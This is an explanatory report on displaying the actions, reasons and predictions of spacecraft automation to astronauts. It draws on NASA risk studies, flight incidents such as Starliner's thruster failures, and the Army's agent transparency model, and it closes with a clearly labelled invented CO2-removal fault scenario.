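# How Crewed Spacecraft Can Show Astronauts What Automated Systems Are Doing

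## Why must astronauts be able to see what an automated system is doing?

Astronauts depend on equipment such as cooling pumps, air purifiers, batteries, solar arrays and oxygen tanks to stay alive, and software runs much of it from minute to minute. On the International Space Station, specialists on Earth do most of the monitoring of both the software and the equipment. A crew on its way to Mars cannot rely on them in the same way, because radio signals take too long to arrive. Software aboard will have to take over many of the specialists' tasks, and the crew will have to keep track of what that software does.

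One example of an automated system is the unit that removes carbon dioxide from the cabin air. In a sealed cabin, the carbon dioxide people exhale would eventually poison them. A simplified version of the unit has two beds of absorbent material that alternate. Cabin air flows through one bed, which traps the gas, while heat drives the trapped gas out of the other bed and into space. Valves then swap the two. Software times the swaps, and when all goes well, nobody aboard has to think about them.

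### How Mission Control looks after the station

*Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) reports about 350,000 sensors on the station and more than 1.5 million lines of code in its American segment. The crew typically cannot see the engineering data, which goes to Mission Control. There, 15 to 20 flight controllers, each an expert in one subsystem, work around the clock in three shifts (McTigue, Panontin and colleagues, *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*). More engineers sit in rooms behind them. *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) puts the total at more than 80 experts a day, with over 600 years of combined experience on their systems.

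If the carbon dioxide level in the station's cabin creeps up, the life-support controller on the ground will probably spot the trend first. Engineers then propose causes (a sticky valve, a weak heater, a faulty sensor) and test them one at a time. Sometimes they ask the crew to check something, and sometimes they command the equipment from the ground. Buckland and colleagues note that the crew may not know about these commands. Teams on the ground also choose the fix, and can put a spare part on the next cargo ship. If an astronaut has to carry out the repair, controllers follow along in real time and often read out the steps.

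A study that Wu and Vera cite divided the station's decision-making into 14 functions. Mission Control performs 11 of them alone, and the crew performs the other three in conversation with the ground. Even with all that help, faults can take a long time to resolve. Wu and Vera mention a loss of performance in the station's carbon dioxide unit and a fault in a cooling valve, which took the ground between two weeks and two months.

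Mission Control plans the crew's day as well. *Autonomous Mission Operations* (Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues) describes a 2012 simulation that copied station practice, in which flight controllers opened the day with a 15-minute conference to brief the crew on the timeline. Astronauts can do some of this planning themselves. *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions* (Marquez) reports a test on the station in which an astronaut arranged a work schedule in space for the first time, using a planning tool called Playbook. Letting the astronaut do this made significant extra work for the ground staff. In a laboratory experiment, novice planners did worse and reported more mental effort as more of the activities had constraints.

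*Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) still describes NASA's operations as almost completely dependent on the ground in real time.

### What distance does to this arrangement

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so distance sets the minimum delay. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) puts the delay on the station at near zero. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. For Artemis, NASA's current lunar programme, Parisi and colleagues expect a round trip of 5 to 14 seconds, compared with 3 seconds on Apollo, because the antenna network adds further delay.

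The one-way communication delay between Earth and Mars ranges from 3 to 22 minutes as the two planets move around the Sun. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delay along four possible routes and found that it would be 15 to 21 minutes while the crew is at Mars. A crew that asks Earth a question must wait at least twice the one-way delay for an answer.

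| Where the crew is | One-way delay | Shortest wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Space station | near zero | near zero |
| Moon, light travel only | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Moon, as expected for Artemis | 2.5 to 7 seconds | 5 to 14 seconds |
| Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| At Mars, on the four routes | 15 to 21 minutes | 30 to 42 minutes |
| Longest delay of a Mars mission | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |

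The wait for advice is longer than the signal's round trip, because engineers need time to work out an answer. Suppose the carbon dioxide level starts to climb on a ship near Mars. The readings take 20 minutes to reach Earth, engineers spend 15 minutes on them, which would be quick, and their advice takes another 20 minutes to come back. It arrives 55 minutes after the readings were taken. In the slides that accompany their paper, Buckland and colleagues use the same three numbers and describe the advice as up to an hour out of date. If a valve has jammed in the meantime, the crew will receive instructions for a fault that has since changed.

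Crews would also go through a period without any advice from Earth. McBrayer and colleagues found that every Mars mission they examined would lose contact once, for roughly two to three weeks depending on the radio frequency, while the Sun lies close to the line between the ship and Earth and disrupts the signal.

Parisi and colleagues outlined which jobs pass to the crew as the round-trip communication delay grows. At about 3 seconds, the crew has to do the piloting. At 5 to 10 seconds, ground controllers can no longer be sure of catching a mistake in time. Between one and five minutes, the crew has to make some urgent decisions alone, and at around ten minutes, they take over all moment-to-moment management of the vehicle. The researchers acknowledge that everything beyond 3 seconds is informed guesswork, because no mission data exist for longer delays.

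### The risk on NASA's list

NASA tracks about 30 risks to the health and performance of people in space. One is that, without today's ground support, the crew may be "unable to adequately respond to unanticipated critical malfunctions", or to perform safety-critical procedures. NASA's page on this risk, last updated in September 2025, is titled *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*. The risk's older name refers to an inadequate "human-systems integration architecture", which means the arrangement of crew, ground experts, machines, data and screens through which a mission gets its work done. The description of the risk has barely changed since then.

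The worry here is an unanticipated fault that is urgent, has no clear cause and has no written procedure, unlike a fire, which crews rehearse for.

NASA's risk board scores each risk for likelihood and consequence. In the slides from Buckland and colleagues, the likelihood score is 5 for every kind of mission, including those in low Earth orbit. The consequence score rises from 2 in low Earth orbit to 3 for missions to the lunar surface and 5 for a full Mars mission. Urgent faults already happen on the station, and they become more likely to kill someone as missions go farther from Earth.

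The likelihood score is based on past anomalies. *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* (Valinia, Folta and colleagues, 2023) lists 67 high-priority anomalies on the station between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 33 were vehicle faults that required urgent diagnosis. They averaged 1.7 a year over the whole period, but three to four a year in the first six years. Wu's 2025 presentation, *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, gives 68 high-priority anomalies and the same 33 urgent faults. It also lists 660 station alarms of the class that calls for immediate action by crew or ground, about 29 a year. Apollo had 362 anomalies over 11 crewed flights, including 35 significant ones, or about three significant anomalies a flight.

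At the station's average of 1.7 urgent faults a year, a crew on a 30-month Mars mission would face about four. At the station's early rate they would face seven to ten, and that rate may be more relevant because a Mars ship on its first voyage will be new. Both estimates may be too high, because the station is larger than a Mars ship would be and has more parts that can break. They also depend on experts' judgments about which incidents were urgent. But if faults occur independently at a steady rate, the rate would have to be about one-sixth of the station's average for a crew to have even odds of meeting none.

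### Why a better screen is not enough

Buckland and colleagues argue that the crew needs much more than better displays. A display helps people and machines communicate, but the crew also has to coordinate with the equipment while carrying out a procedure, and to cooperate in solving problems that no procedure covers. The loss of 80 experts damages all three. Even if a screen showed the Mars crew exactly which valve in the carbon dioxide unit had cracked, they would still need a spare or the means to make one, a unit that opens up for repair, and the skill to do the job.

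Their slides also reject four other remedies as insufficient on their own: more reliable hardware, artificial intelligence, continued help from Mission Control despite the delay, and more training. The mission needs progress on all four. On training, the slides quote an expert who points out that four people with 25 years' experience each cannot replace ten people with ten years each at ten different consoles. Both groups have 100 years of experience in total, but the group of four knows fewer systems.

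This argument limits what we should expect from the displays and methods described in the rest of this report, but they are still necessary. Valinia and colleagues argue that collaboration between the crew and onboard systems depends on coordination, which depends on interfaces that communicate something meaningful.

### Automation as the remedy, and the problem it brings

Four people cannot monitor everything that 80 people used to, so software has to do most of the monitoring, and nearly all of this work is based on that plan. Valinia and colleagues list artificial intelligence that monitors data and identifies trends first among the aids needed.

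Some evidence suggests that such help works. In a 2012 simulation by Frank and colleagues, experienced astronauts and flight controllers repeatedly ran a two-hour slice of a deep-space mission, with one-way communication delays between 1.2 seconds and five minutes. Some runs used tools like those on the space station. Others added software that diagnosed faults and recommended procedures, a display that tracked progress through each procedure, and text messaging. As the delay rose from 50 seconds to five minutes, the crew's ratings of their own workload rose with the station-style tools but fell or stayed flat with the added tools. These findings were preliminary, and the station-style runs came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The added tools were also tested together, so it is hard to tell which ones helped, and one-way delays at Mars can be much longer than five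 minutes.

*Automation* means that software or a machine carries out a task without a person commanding each step. *Autonomy* means independence from outside direction. Wu and Vera report that Terry Fong, a NASA scientist, distinguishes autonomy from both automation and artificial intelligence, although it often relies on the first and may use the second. People can also have autonomy. Marquez defines astronaut autonomy as the ability to work more independently from Mission Control. A Mars crew would gain autonomy from Earth partly by handing work to automation, but people tend to lose track of work they hand over.

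Suppose a valve in the carbon dioxide unit begins to move slowly. The software detects this and lengthens the cycle to compensate, so the air stays clean and no alarm sounds for three weeks. Then the valve sticks and the carbon dioxide level climbs. An astronaut who has not looked at the unit for a month has to work out what is wrong, and must first discover that it has been running abnormally for some time. Someone who had operated the unit by hand would already know about the slow valve and the longer cycle. Researchers describe the astronaut in this position as "out of the loop".

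Controllers already send some commands to the space station without the crew's knowledge. This does little harm because the crew can radio the controller who sent a command and ask about it. If software sends the commands instead, there may be no person who can explain them.

Wu and Vera note that the diagnostic aids NASA has tested can help only with problems their designers foresaw, and they cite a warning that users tend to trust imperfect aids too much. A crew that is out of practice must therefore handle the faults nobody foresaw. Wu adds that automated systems can increase people's workload when things go wrong, if the designers did not plan for the people using them.

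Better artificial intelligence may handle the unforeseen faults as well, but it would still change settings on equipment that keeps the crew alive, and the crew would still have to know about those changes. Buckland and colleagues did not think in 2022 that AI would replace human problem-solving, and in 2025 Wu still listed systems that can solve novel problems among the hardest open challenges. These are expert judgements rather than results of trials, and the technology has moved fast, so they deserve less weight than the anomaly counts.

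Sending all the raw data to the cabin would not solve this. McTigue and colleagues note that a crew member may have little more screen space than a laptop, and much less time and expertise than a controller. They describe a training exercise in which a failed computer cut off the readings from a cooling loop. The trainee controllers, working as a full team, did not grasp what the loss meant and put off restarting the computer. When the instructors then simulated a leak of toxic ammonia, the trainees had no data on it and could not isolate it.

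### What researchers measure

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on, and it has three levels: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. An astronaut might perceive that the carbon dioxide reading has gone up, understand that a slow valve is the cause, and anticipate that the carbon dioxide will pass its limit by evening. Researchers commonly measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking participants questions about each level.

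*Mode awareness* is narrower and means knowing which operating mode the automated system is in and what it will do in that mode. If the unit has gone into standby but the astronaut believes it is running, she may look for a broken valve when no valve is broken. Researchers test mode awareness by asking people to name the current mode and predict the system's next action, or by timing how quickly they notice a mode change.

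*Transparency* is the extent to which an interface shows a person the system's actions, the reasons for them, their expected results and any uncertainty while the system works. A display that shows the longer cycle, the slow valve causing it and the expected carbon dioxide level is much more transparent than one that shows only a green light. Researchers can check which of these items a display contains, then question users to find out whether they took in the information.

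*Workload* is the mental effort a task demands. People usually rate it on a scale after the task, and Frank and colleagues also had their participants explain their ratings in writing. Each extra item on a screen adds to workload because it takes effort to read.

*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on the system, and it can be too high or too low. An astronaut with too much trust accepts a normal reading from a failed sensor, while one with too little gets up at night to check the unit by hand. Trust is calibrated if people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Questionnaires measure how much people trust a system, but to find out whether that trust is calibrated, researchers have to include trials in which the system is wrong and count how often people follow it anyway.

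## What has happened in flight when crews could not read the automation?

Researchers have almost no measurements of situation awareness from spaceflight, because they cannot pause a real docking to question the crew. The evidence comes mostly from accident investigations and from what astronauts said afterwards. Holden, Ezer and Vos reviewed this evidence for NASA in *Risk of Inadequate Human-Computer Interaction* and placed most of it in the lower two of the agency's four grades, which cover case studies and expert opinion. They suspect that the record understates the problem, because ground controllers correct mistakes and supply missing information before anything goes wrong.

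A poor display was a main cause of the trouble in some of the cases below, while in others hardware broke and the displays only made the fault harder to understand.

### Apollo 10, Mir and the space station

During Apollo 10, a 1969 mission that flew to the Moon without landing, a spacecraft spun out of control and would have hit the Moon if the crew had not recovered it. Holden and colleagues attribute this to mode confusion, caused by a poor display of the operating mode and poor communication within the crew. If two people share the controls, one can change the mode without the other knowing.

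Aircraft fly far more often than spacecraft, and two of the accidents in the same review show different ways a mode problem can arise. In 1983 Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed more than 200 miles off its route into Soviet territory, where Soviet forces shot it down, killing everyone aboard. The autopilot's display did not accurately show which mode was engaged and gave the pilots too little information about which modes were active and which were only armed, meaning set to take over later. In 2009 a faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 caused the automatic throttle to cut engine power on the approach to Amsterdam. A box around the airspeed turned amber and flashed for ten seconds, and there were several other warnings. The pilots, perhaps distracted by a landing checklist, did not react in time, and the aircraft crashed. A more complete mode display might have saved the Korean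 aircraft, but the Turkish crew already had the information on their screens and needed something to draw their attention to it.

In June 1997, a Progress cargo ship struck the Russian station Mir and ruptured its hull, and the crew came close to abandoning the station. A cosmonaut inside Mir was steering the ship by remote control, with a television picture but no direct reading of its distance. He lacked information he needed to fly by hand, rather than an understanding of an automated system. Automation and other equipment may still have contributed indirectly. Holden and colleagues report that repeated system failures had left the crew stressed and overworked, which probably made them less vigilant.

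The International Space Station's crew operates its systems through laptops. In 2000 NASA's inspector general examined the laptops' displays and found missing indicators, wrong information, inconsistencies and clumsy navigation. The developers had worked without formal display requirements, prototypes or human factors engineering, the practice of designing equipment around what people can perceive and do. NASA made some changes, but according to Holden and colleagues many displays remained so hard to use that ground staff operated them instead of the crew, which would not be possible for a crew near Mars.

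Shuttle crews reported that the station's robotic arm nearly hit an antenna because their display was only partly up to date. They were using a graphics program to follow the station's arm and the Shuttle's arm. The program received the Shuttle arm's joint angles continuously, but someone had to type in the station arm's position. Holden and colleagues think a live feed for both arms might have prevented the near miss. The crew also asked for a warning whenever an arm came near a structure.

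On another Shuttle flight, the flight software and the training software measured from different zero points, which were four inches apart. Neither the crew nor the flight controllers knew. Astronauts who had practised with the training software could have misread the screen even if every number on it was correct.

### The redesign of the Shuttle's cockpit

The Shuttle is the best-documented example of displays that made a spacecraft hard to read, and of an attempt to fix them. McCandless (2004), in *Collaboration on Upgrades to the Space Shuttle Cockpit*, lists the flaws in the original 1981 design. The forward cockpit had only three single-colour screens for text displays. Related information was scattered over several pages, which astronauts had to memorise by number. Page 23, for the small steering thrusters, was a grid of abbreviations and figures. In McCandless's example, the visible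 signs that a valve has closed are the letters CL at the top of a column of OPs and asterisks beside three of the thrusters.

Shuttle crews also relied heavily on memory to diagnose faults. In *Improved Situational Awareness Produced by the Space Shuttle Cockpit Avionics Upgrade*, Smithgall (2004) says that crews recognised obscure problems by the pattern of warning lights, which they called a Christmas tree, and had hundreds of pages of printed manuals as a backup. Training a Shuttle pilot took at least two to three years.

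McCandless illustrates this with one fault, a stalled electric motor. After the alarm, the pilot needs 30 to 45 seconds to recognise the pattern. He then finds the right book and page and works through a procedure with three or four loops, moving between displays and switches. He checks that the problem has gone, looks up what else it affects, and uses reference cards to work out which failure would now be the most dangerous. The task calls for five displays, but he has only one. The work takes his full attention for about four minutes, during which the commander cannot see the data for monitoring navigation and trajectory. McCandless lists situation awareness at this point as "Lost". The climb to orbit lasted about eight and a half minutes, so a fault during it would occupy the pilot for nearly half that time.

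Around 2000 NASA replaced the four single-colour screens and the mechanical instruments with 11 colour flat panels. Smithgall writes in *COTS Content in a Critical Manned Space Application* that the new panels improved reliability and visibility, but acknowledges that they did not directly improve how crew and machine worked together. Westenhaver (2012) explains in *A Human Factors Evaluation of the Space Shuttle Cockpit Avionics Upgrade* that this was because the panels reproduced page layouts from the 1970s, so astronauts still saw the same grids of abbreviations.

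A second project, the Cockpit Avionics Upgrade, set out to change what the displays showed. Between 1999 and 2003, teams of five to ten people redesigned about 70 display pages. A typical team had one or two each of astronauts, engineers, astronaut trainers, Mission Control staff and human factors scientists. They grouped scattered information and replaced columns of text with graphics and colour. A new fault summary put the state of the engines, computers, electrical power, cooling and hydraulics on one page. Huemer, Matessa and McCann's *Fault management during dynamic spacecraft flight* describes the purpose as matching the summary displays more closely to the crew's mental picture of how each system is built and what mode it is in.

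NASA compared the old and new pages in simulators. In the largest trial, several teams of astronauts used an early version of the new system for a month in the Shuttle's motion simulator at Johnson Space Center. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center then analysed the results. *Case Study of the Space Shuttle Cockpit Avionics Upgrade Software* reports a "better than expected" rise in situation awareness and fall in workload. That phrase compares the gains with the team's expectations but does not show how large they were. Ames also compared the pages in a simpler, fixed simulator, using launches in which things went wrong and an eye tracker to record where people looked.

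Astronauts had helped design the new pages, which may have biased their colleagues in favor of them, and workload ratings are especially open to that bias. But astronauts had also spent years memorizing the old pages, which should have favored the old layouts. A gain despite that practice is fairly good evidence that the new layouts were easier to understand, although it does not show which of the many changes helped.

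NASA cancelled the project late in its development, so no Shuttle flew with the new displays. In 2004, McCandless had listed the arguments against the project, which were that there was no money for it, that crews could be trained well enough on the old displays, and that the Shuttle would make only a handful of flights with the new ones before it retired. He also argued that the redesign would improve safety and provide a foundation for the cockpit of the next crewed spacecraft, which became Orion.

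### Starliner loses its thrusters

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on its first flight with a crew. Starliner is designed to dock by itself. It steers with 28 small thrusters, in four groups of seven. Its software monitors the thrusters and stops using any that seem to have failed. As the capsule approached the station, the software stopped using five of them.

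Wilmore watched the station and flew while Williams, who had the procedures book and the system displays, went through the thruster pages trying to work out what was happening. The crew knew which thrusters they had lost but not why. Williams explained in the USS Constitution Museum's *Episode 1*, a podcast recorded after her return, that in training a thruster had either worked or been blocked. Now several were weak, and the software stopped using any thruster that produced less than half its intended thrust. Mission Control asked after each test firing whether the astronauts had seen or heard it. They could hear the valves opening, but a valve can open normally on a thruster that produces little thrust.

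The crew did know what the automatic system would do next. Williams said that if it stayed in control, it would detect the lost thrusters and fly the capsule away from the station. The astronauts did not want that, because Starliner needed the same thrusters to hold its position for the return to Earth, and they were not sure it could get home. At about 265 metres from the station, Mission Control told Wilmore to take manual control. In situation-awareness terms, he and Williams could perceive the failures and anticipate the software's response, but they did not understand the cause.

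Berger interviewed both astronauts in 2025 for *Starliner's flight to the space station was far wilder*. The sequence below follows Wilmore's account. "Full control" means being able to move in every direction and turn about every axis.

| What happened | Thrusters out | What the crew could still afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Two thrusters fail on the way in | 2 | one more before losing full control |
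| A third fails, with Wilmore flying by hand | 3 | none |
| A fourth fails | 4 | full control already gone; no forward movement |
| First reset brings two back | 2 | one more |
| A fifth fails | 3 | none |
| Second reset brings back all but one | 1 | enough margin to return to automatic flight |

Even when a pilot flies Starliner manually, a computer chooses which thrusters to fire in response to the hand controller. After losing four thrusters, Wilmore realised that he had never had a reason to ask how the computer kept the craft balanced. He found the controls sluggish and had to guess how much control he had left. The capsule's nose had also begun to drift. Williams added that the capsule navigated by keeping the station in view of its cameras, and that the system would have aborted the approach if the nose had drifted too far.

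Wilmore had to take his hands off the controls while Mission Control reset the thrusters by overriding the flight computer and firing each one. Williams relayed the countdown between Mission Control and Wilmore, who was too busy to press the button to talk. A crew near Mars would have had to find the override on their own and decide whether to use it.

Once four thrusters were working again, Mission Control wanted to return the capsule to automatic flight for the last 200 metres, and both astronauts hesitated. Wilmore told Berger that he feared he might not get manual control back if he gave it up. Williams wondered whether the automatic system was itself causing the failures, but she could not tell from the cockpit, which displayed only part of the data. Engineers on the ground could see the pressure inside some of the thrusters' combustion chambers, which indicated that the thrusters really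 were weak. Williams says the controllers were also able to change the rule that excluded any thruster below half power. Wilmore handed over control, and Starliner docked.

With a chamber-pressure reading on board, Williams could have checked for herself whether the software was cutting off healthy thrusters. The reading would have helped less with Wilmore's concern about what the system would allow him to do later. He needed to know how to regain manual control and whether anything could block it.

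NASA released its investigation in February 2026. According to the findings reproduced in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), the most probable causes were physical. Some of the oxidiser, which the fuel needs to burn, had turned to vapour, and deformed Teflon parts in the valves had restricted the flow. Investigators cleared Wilmore's manual flying of any specific part in the shutdowns, but listed the mechanical demands of the guidance system's firing commands as a contributing factor. The software correctly classified the thrusters as weak, but its own commands may have helped weaken them, which gives some support to Williams's suspicion.

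Better displays would not have prevented any of this. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) summarises the investigation's three root causes as NASA's hands-off management of the contract, poor systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture at NASA that accepted too much risk in order to have two companies flying crews. The investigation's report also backed the decision to continue to the station, since backing away or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problem worse. Its closest recommendation on the visibility of the automation is to improve telemetry sampling rates so that people can detect and resolve faults more easily. Even Mission Control, with far more data than the cockpit, had an incomplete view.

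Starliner returned in September 2024 without its crew, who came back on another spacecraft the following March. NASA has since classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the cost. The agency says it will not put another crew on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system.

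### Orion and Artemis II

Orion, the capsule for NASA's lunar missions, relies on screens much more than the Shuttle did. Holden and colleagues note that the Shuttle had hundreds of physical switches and buttons, while exploration vehicles mainly use screens, on which the crew selects items with a hand-held device. Crews therefore have a greater need to read the screens during launch, and early in Orion's development NASA worried that Ares, the rocket then planned for it, would shake the crew harder than the Shuttle had. Tests on vibrating seats found no significant loss in reading ordinary 10- and 14-point text at vibrations of up to 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity). Stronger shaking may make text harder to read.

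People can overlook text even when it is legible. In trials of displays for a future crewed spacecraft, described by Holden and colleagues, participants made errors because they divided their attention badly between the electronic procedures and the system displays. The procedure software brought up the relevant display and command at each step, and the reviewers warn that people may rely on this help too much. An astronaut who follows the prompts may stop checking whether the equipment is responding as it should. The designers were looking for ways to get crews to divide their attention more evenly.

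Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 on Orion's first crewed flight. Automated systems did most of the flying, including the large engine burns. About three hours after launch, the crew switched Orion to manual for a test of about 70 minutes, approaching and backing away from their rocket's detached upper stage. The stage carried an alignment target about two feet across. According to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026), this was the first time anyone had flown Orion by hand. Victor Glover, the pilot, used one hand controller to turn the capsule and another to move it. NASA says controllers in Houston monitored the spacecraft as the crew switched to manual.

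In a second test on 4 April, on the way to the Moon, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns at the controls for 41 minutes (Starlust, *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo*, 2026). They tried two thruster modes, one with six degrees of freedom, in which the pilot controls both position and orientation, and one with three.

NASA called the first demonstration a success and said it had provided valuable data on how Orion performs close to another spacecraft. Before the flight, Glover told reporters that the aim was to make sure Orion's flying qualities suited more complex missions, such as docking with a lunar lander, according to Aerospace America. Both tests were therefore about handling, meaning how precisely and predictably the craft responds to the pilot. A craft can handle well even if its crew can't tell what the automatic system is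 doing or what it will do when they hand control back.

Starliner showed that a spacecraft can handle well and still leave its crew unable to tell why something is going wrong. On the first day in orbit, Wilmore was so impressed by its handling that he was tempted to give it the top score on the test pilots' scale, which he had never given to anything. A day later he was flying it without knowing why its thrusters were dropping out. A comparable test for Orion would have to include a fault and ask the crew what the automatic system had done about it and what it would do next. Artemis III will be a more demanding setting than Artemis II, since the current plan for 2027 has Orion docking in Earth orbit with one or both of the commercial lunar landers.

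## What must the interface tell the crew about the system's actions and intentions?

Starliner's crew knew what the software had done and what it would do next, but not why the thrusters were failing. Because a crew can know two of these things without knowing the third, designers need to consider each one separately when deciding what to display.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) lists what an interface should tell soldiers about the actions and intentions of the robots and planning software they work with. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed the list at the US Army Research Laboratory and called it the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. An agent here is a robot or program that pursues a goal with some independence, which would include the software that runs a spacecraft's life support.

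### The three levels of the model

The model takes its structure from the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, and Chen and colleagues adapted them to describe what the screen has to supply. Slides from 2021 on the website of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, present the levels as questions: what is the system doing and trying to achieve, why is it doing that, and what should the operator expect to happen?

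Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goal, its progress and the action it proposes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles, which shows a proposed route as a dashed line on the map and makes the line solid once the operator confirms the plan. Astronauts need to see the same distinction between a valve the software has closed and one it is about to close.

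Level 2 covers the system's reasons and constraints, such as limited fuel or blocked terrain. Suppose the software sends a distant vehicle to a target when another is much closer. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, icons are larger for vehicles that can arrive sooner and more solid for vehicles that are better equipped for the job. The closer vehicle appears as a large, faint icon, so the operator can see at a glance why the software didn't choose it.

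Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is. Uncertainty is hard to show well. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small as a percentage but large as odds, which go from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues found that research on how to show uncertainty is inconsistent. They suggest considering ranges instead of single probabilities, using graphics when people have to compare uncertainties, and training people to interpret extreme values.

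Wording also matters, because people take more risks when a choice is described as a possible loss than as a possible gain. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that interfaces for military missions show the chance of success. This may work less well for life support, because a crew that reads "95% likely to start" may not prepare for a failure to start.

A display does not always need all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its expected result may be enough for a decision. If the cabin is losing air, the crew needs to know which hatch the software is closing and how long the air will last. They can find out later why the software chose that hatch.

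Chen and colleagues expect transparency to calibrate people's trust in a system, not to increase it. If the display reveals that the system is unreliable, people should trust it less. They also describe three ways a person can fail: overriding a correct action, accepting a wrong one, or rightly rejecting a wrong one but replacing it with a different mistake. Showing the system's reasons may help most with the third, because a person can know that the system is wrong without knowing what the right action would be.

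Some experiments support including predictions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviews one in which participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. Adding predictions to a display that already showed the robot's state and reasons helped participants predict what it would do and understand its reasons. Showing the uncertainty as well gave no further benefit. In another experiment, students had to accept or reject software's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and they did best when the display included uncertainty. The results probably differed because the students had to make a decision that depended on how uncertain the software's plans were, while the people watching the robot did not.

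### An invented example: a stuck valve at night

The following case and its numbers are invented. A ship on its way to Mars has two units for removing carbon dioxide (CO2), one running and the other in reserve. At 02:10, while all four crew members sleep, a valve in Unit 1 sticks. The software shuts Unit 1 down and starts Unit 2, which has to warm up before it can remove any CO2. With neither unit working, the CO2 in the cabin rises by 0.4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg, a unit of pressure) every hour. The crew's limit is 4.0 mmHg. An alert wakes one astronaut, who looks at the screen at 02:15.

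| What the display adds | What the astronaut reads |
|---|---|
| Alarm only | CO2 removal fault. |
| Level 1: state, goal and action | Unit 1 off. Unit 2 warming up, not yet removing CO2. Goal: keep cabin CO2 below 4.0 mmHg. Now 2.0. |
| Level 2: reasons and constraints | Unit 1 valve 3 stopped half open at 02:10 and did not respond to two more commands. Running Unit 1 like this could vent cabin air into space. Power available for one unit only. |
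| Level 3: prediction | Unit 2 working fully at 03:15. CO2 peaks at 2.4 and returns to 2.0 by 08:00. If Unit 2 does not start, CO2 reaches 4.0 at 07:15. |
| Level 3: uncertainty | Warm-up takes 50 to 90 minutes, so Unit 2 may not work fully until 03:45. Peak 2.3 to 2.6. Forecast assumes four people asleep. The fault may be in valve 3's position sensor, not the valve. |

With only the alarm, the astronaut knows that she has a problem but not that the software is already dealing with it. She might restart Unit 1 or try to start Unit 2 by hand, and either could interfere with what the software is doing.

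Once she knows the state and the planned action, she can decide whether to let the software continue. She usually would, but if a crewmate took a filter out of Unit 2 for cleaning the day before and nobody recorded it, she has to stop the start-up because the software can't detect that the filter is missing.

She can use the reasons to decide what to repair and what to leave alone. She can look for a spare for valve 3, and she knows not to restart Unit 1 even if the carbon dioxide begins to rise. Because power is limited, she also can't test Unit 1 while Unit 2 is running unless she switches something else off.

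The prediction lets her decide whether to wake the others. If Unit 2 fails to start, the cabin will reach its limit five hours after she reads the message. She should know by 03:15 whether it has started, which would leave four hours to fix one of the units or set up an emergency supply of absorbent canisters. She can set an alarm and let her crewmates sleep.

The uncertainty changes the time on that alarm. If the display gave only 03:15, she might conclude at 03:20 that Unit 2 had failed and start taking apart a healthy machine. Because she knows the warm-up can take 90 minutes, she can wait until 03:45 and still have three and a half hours left. She also knows to check the position of valve 3 by eye before removing it, since the sensor may be wrong and the ship carries few spare valves.

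Reading all these messages would take about half a minute, which is a long time for someone who has just woken up. A designer could show the state and the prediction first and put the rest one tap away, because extra text adds to the crew's workload. The software would also need to translate its internal codes into words the crew uses.

Small details of wording can matter. In an experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while software called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and chose better routes and was less likely to accept bad advice. A third group saw the reason and the time of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", and did about as badly as the group that saw no reasons. The researchers suspect that the time was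 ambiguous. It could mean that the fog was an hour old or an hour away. To avoid this kind of ambiguity, the carbon dioxide messages give clock times and include what happens at each one.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The reasons brought no clear benefit, and participants who had rated themselves as prone to complacency seemed to do worse with them. How much a reason helps may therefore depend on what other information the reader can see.

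### What the crew tells the system

In the original model, information flows only from the system to the person. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended it in 2018 so that information also flows from the person to the system, and they called this bidirectional transparency. The person can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the forecast at any time.

All three could occur in the carbon dioxide example. The astronaut could tell the software not to start Unit 2 because its filter is missing. She could report that she replaced the position sensor on valve 3 the day before, which makes a sensor fault or a loose connector more likely. Or she could say that two of the crew will be exercising at 06:00 and breathing out more carbon dioxide than forecast.

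The extended model also links the three levels. A new plan changes which constraints matter and what results to expect, and a failed prediction should lead the system to reconsider its plan. If the astronaut stops Unit 2, the display must therefore replace the old forecast at once, because a screen that still predicted a peak of 2.4 would be dangerously wrong.

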